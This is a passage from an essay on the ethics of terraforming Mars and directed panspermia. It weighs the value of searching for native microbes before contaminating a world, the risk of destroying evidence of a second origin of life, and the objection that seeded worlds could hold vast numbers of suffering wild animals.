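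$$\frac{L}{B} > 1 + d \times \frac{1 - ps}{ps}$$

The table shows how many times larger the loss must be than the benefit for waiting to be the right choice. The second column assumes that another search would be just as good and wouldn't tend to miss the same microbes.

| What waiting costs | Before any search | After one search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the benefit | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10% of the benefit | 2.2 | 6.7 |
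| Half of the benefit | 6.8 | 29 |
| All of it, because waiting means never going ahead | 10 | 46 |

The first row is probably the most realistic. If a warmer Mars would provide a steady benefit for 10,000 years, spending a century searching for life first would forfeit 1% of it. Searching first is right for anyone who thinks destroying Martian life would be even slightly worse than giving up the project. One negative result might not be enough, since a second century-long search would be worthwhile if the loss from destroying Martian life were 1.6 times the benefit.

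How much a negative result lowers the probability of life depends on how likely the search was to find it. If most surviving microbes were deep underground and a surface search had only a 20% chance of finding them, a negative result would lower the probability of life from 10% to 8%. Going ahead would then be wrong if the loss were more than 12 times the benefit, compared with 10 times before the search. This is why DeBenedictis and colleagues want to look for deep aquifers as well as bring back soil. For the same reason, a second search should look in different places from the first.

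The size of $L$ depends partly on the moral views above. For someone who cares only about sentient beings, the microbes themselves add nothing to $L$. But contamination could destroy the best available evidence on how common life is. Discovering a second, independent origin of life would raise the odds that life is common far more than life's early start on Earth does. Plans to settle distant galaxies depend partly on those odds, so the evidence could affect far more sentient beings than will ever live on Mars.

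If Mars has living microbes, microbes from Earth might eat or displace them before biologists could sequence their genes. Traces of extinct life are more vulnerable because they may consist only of organic molecules and slight differences in isotopes, which melting and new growth could easily disturb. Mars is more likely to have had life at some point than to have it now, so the chance of losing evidence is higher than the 10% in the example.

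This evidence would be much weaker if Martian life turned out to be related to ours. Any life on Europa or Enceladus is less likely to be related to ours, which is a good reason for COSPAR to protect both moons for 1,000 years.

### Sending life to other stars

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending life to other worlds. Microbes are small and can survive in a dormant state, so sending them to another star would be far easier than sending people. The chemist Michael Mautner values life for its own sake and has argued for seeding the universe with it. The physicist Claudius Gros proposes sending microbes to planets that stay habitable too briefly for complex life to evolve without help.

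The case for seeding is stronger if life rarely starts on its own, because most suitable planets would then stay lifeless unless someone seeded them. If life starts on nearly every suitable planet, seeding adds little, because most targets already have life or will soon. If life is rare, a disaster on Earth might also end all life within reach, and spreading it would guard against that. In Live Science, the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth makes a similar argument for terraforming. He says that because we know of no life elsewhere, we have a duty both to conserve it on Earth and to consider spreading it.

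The effect of seeding also depends on why sentient life is rare. If the origin of life is the hard step, seeding skips it. But if complex cells are the hard step, planets with microbes may already be common, and most seeded planets would never have anything but microbes. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, about one living world in 2,000 ever has sentient animals. Seeding a million lifeless planets would then lead to about 500 with sentient animals, probably after billions of years. If the microbes sent could reliably evolve into complex life, as Gros hopes, the figure would rise to about 50,000.

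The philosopher Oskari Sivula considers the argument that a galaxy with life would be better than one without it, even if it had more suffering than happiness. He doubts that this would convince anyone who worries about suffering, unless they also value the existence of life very highly. Those who value only sentient beings have to ask whether the animals in such a galaxy would have good lives.

### Wild animals on seeded worlds

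The philosopher Gary O'Brien objects to directed panspermia because it could create vast numbers of wild animals with bad lives. Suppose a fish lays 10,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population stays the same size. On average, two of her young live to breed, and the other 9,998 die before they can, often from hunger, disease or predators. O'Brien argues that evolution favours scarcity and conflict, so we should expect both on other planets.

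*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* develops this objection and answers three replies. One reply is that anyone who opposes creating wild animals should also want to kill those on Earth, but we can think it wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Animals that already exist usually try to stay alive, while those nobody has created have no such interest.

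Another reply is that wild animals feel more pleasure than suffering. Some biologists and philosophers defend this, but the evidence is weak, partly because nobody knows how to compare a few good lives with thousands of short ones. The same uncertainty weakens O'Brien's objection, since many young animals may die before they can feel anything. The paper argues that a slight expected surplus of pleasure is too low a standard for creating beings who can't consent and may suffer terribly, so it doesn't need to show that suffering is greater.

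The third reply is that living things or ecosystems have value that outweighs the suffering. Sivula thinks it may be reckless to risk creating a great deal of suffering, which we know is bad, for something that is only plausibly good. This worry is reasonable, but it will not persuade people who are as sure that life is valuable as they are that pain is bad.

The paper adds that natural selection favours pain because it teaches animals very effectively to avoid danger. This is a good reason to expect some pain wherever sentient animals evolve. It is weaker evidence that they would suffer more than they enjoyed, since pleasure also guides behaviour. The paper cites evidence that punishment generally works better than reward, but this evidence comes from life on Earth and is little guide to how long each feeling lasts.

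The paper accepts that the argument also counts against spreading wild ecosystems into deserts and other nearly lifeless parts of Earth, a conclusion many environmentalists would reject. But there is a strong argument for delay that doesn't depend on whether wild animals have good lives. People can seed a planet later if they learn that its animals would probably do well, but once life has spread across a planet around another star, they may never be able to remove it.

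Sivula has called for research into spreading life with little or no suffering. One way might be to choose planets that will become uninhabitable before animals can evolve. But Gros's plan is meant to give complex life a chance to evolve on such planets, so it would work against the goal of avoiding suffering. Engineers could also try to design microbes that could never evolve into animals, but they couldn't be sure the design would hold for a billion years.

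### Natives that nobody noticed

Seeding could also harm life that was there first. Suppose probes reach 1,000 planets, look for microbes with the same 80% chance of finding them as in the Mars example, and seed every planet that seems lifeless:

| Share of suitable planets with life | Lifeless planets seeded | Inhabited planets seeded by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 20 |
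| 1 in a million | Almost 1,000 | Almost certainly none |

So if life is rare, seeding adds more and is less likely to harm native life. But nobody knows which row is right, and seeding would make it harder to find out, because a probe that released microbes on arrival could destroy the evidence of native life. An 80% detection rate is optimistic for a small robot looking for unfamiliar microbes that may live kilometres underground.

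COSPAR's categories cover only the solar system, so they set no limits on a probe to another star. *A Call to Address Humanity’s Cosmic Footprint* (Normier, Boujibar and colleagues, 2025) calls for lasting international oversight and a public registry of humanity's effects beyond Earth. It also asks whether a single government, company or person should be able to decide to spread life. Gros and Sivula both signed it.

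An international agreement not to seed any planet until scientists have searched it thoroughly for life would have little downside, since most lifeless planets will still be there in a thousand years. Waiting might have a greater downside for planets that are habitable only briefly, but even those can stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.
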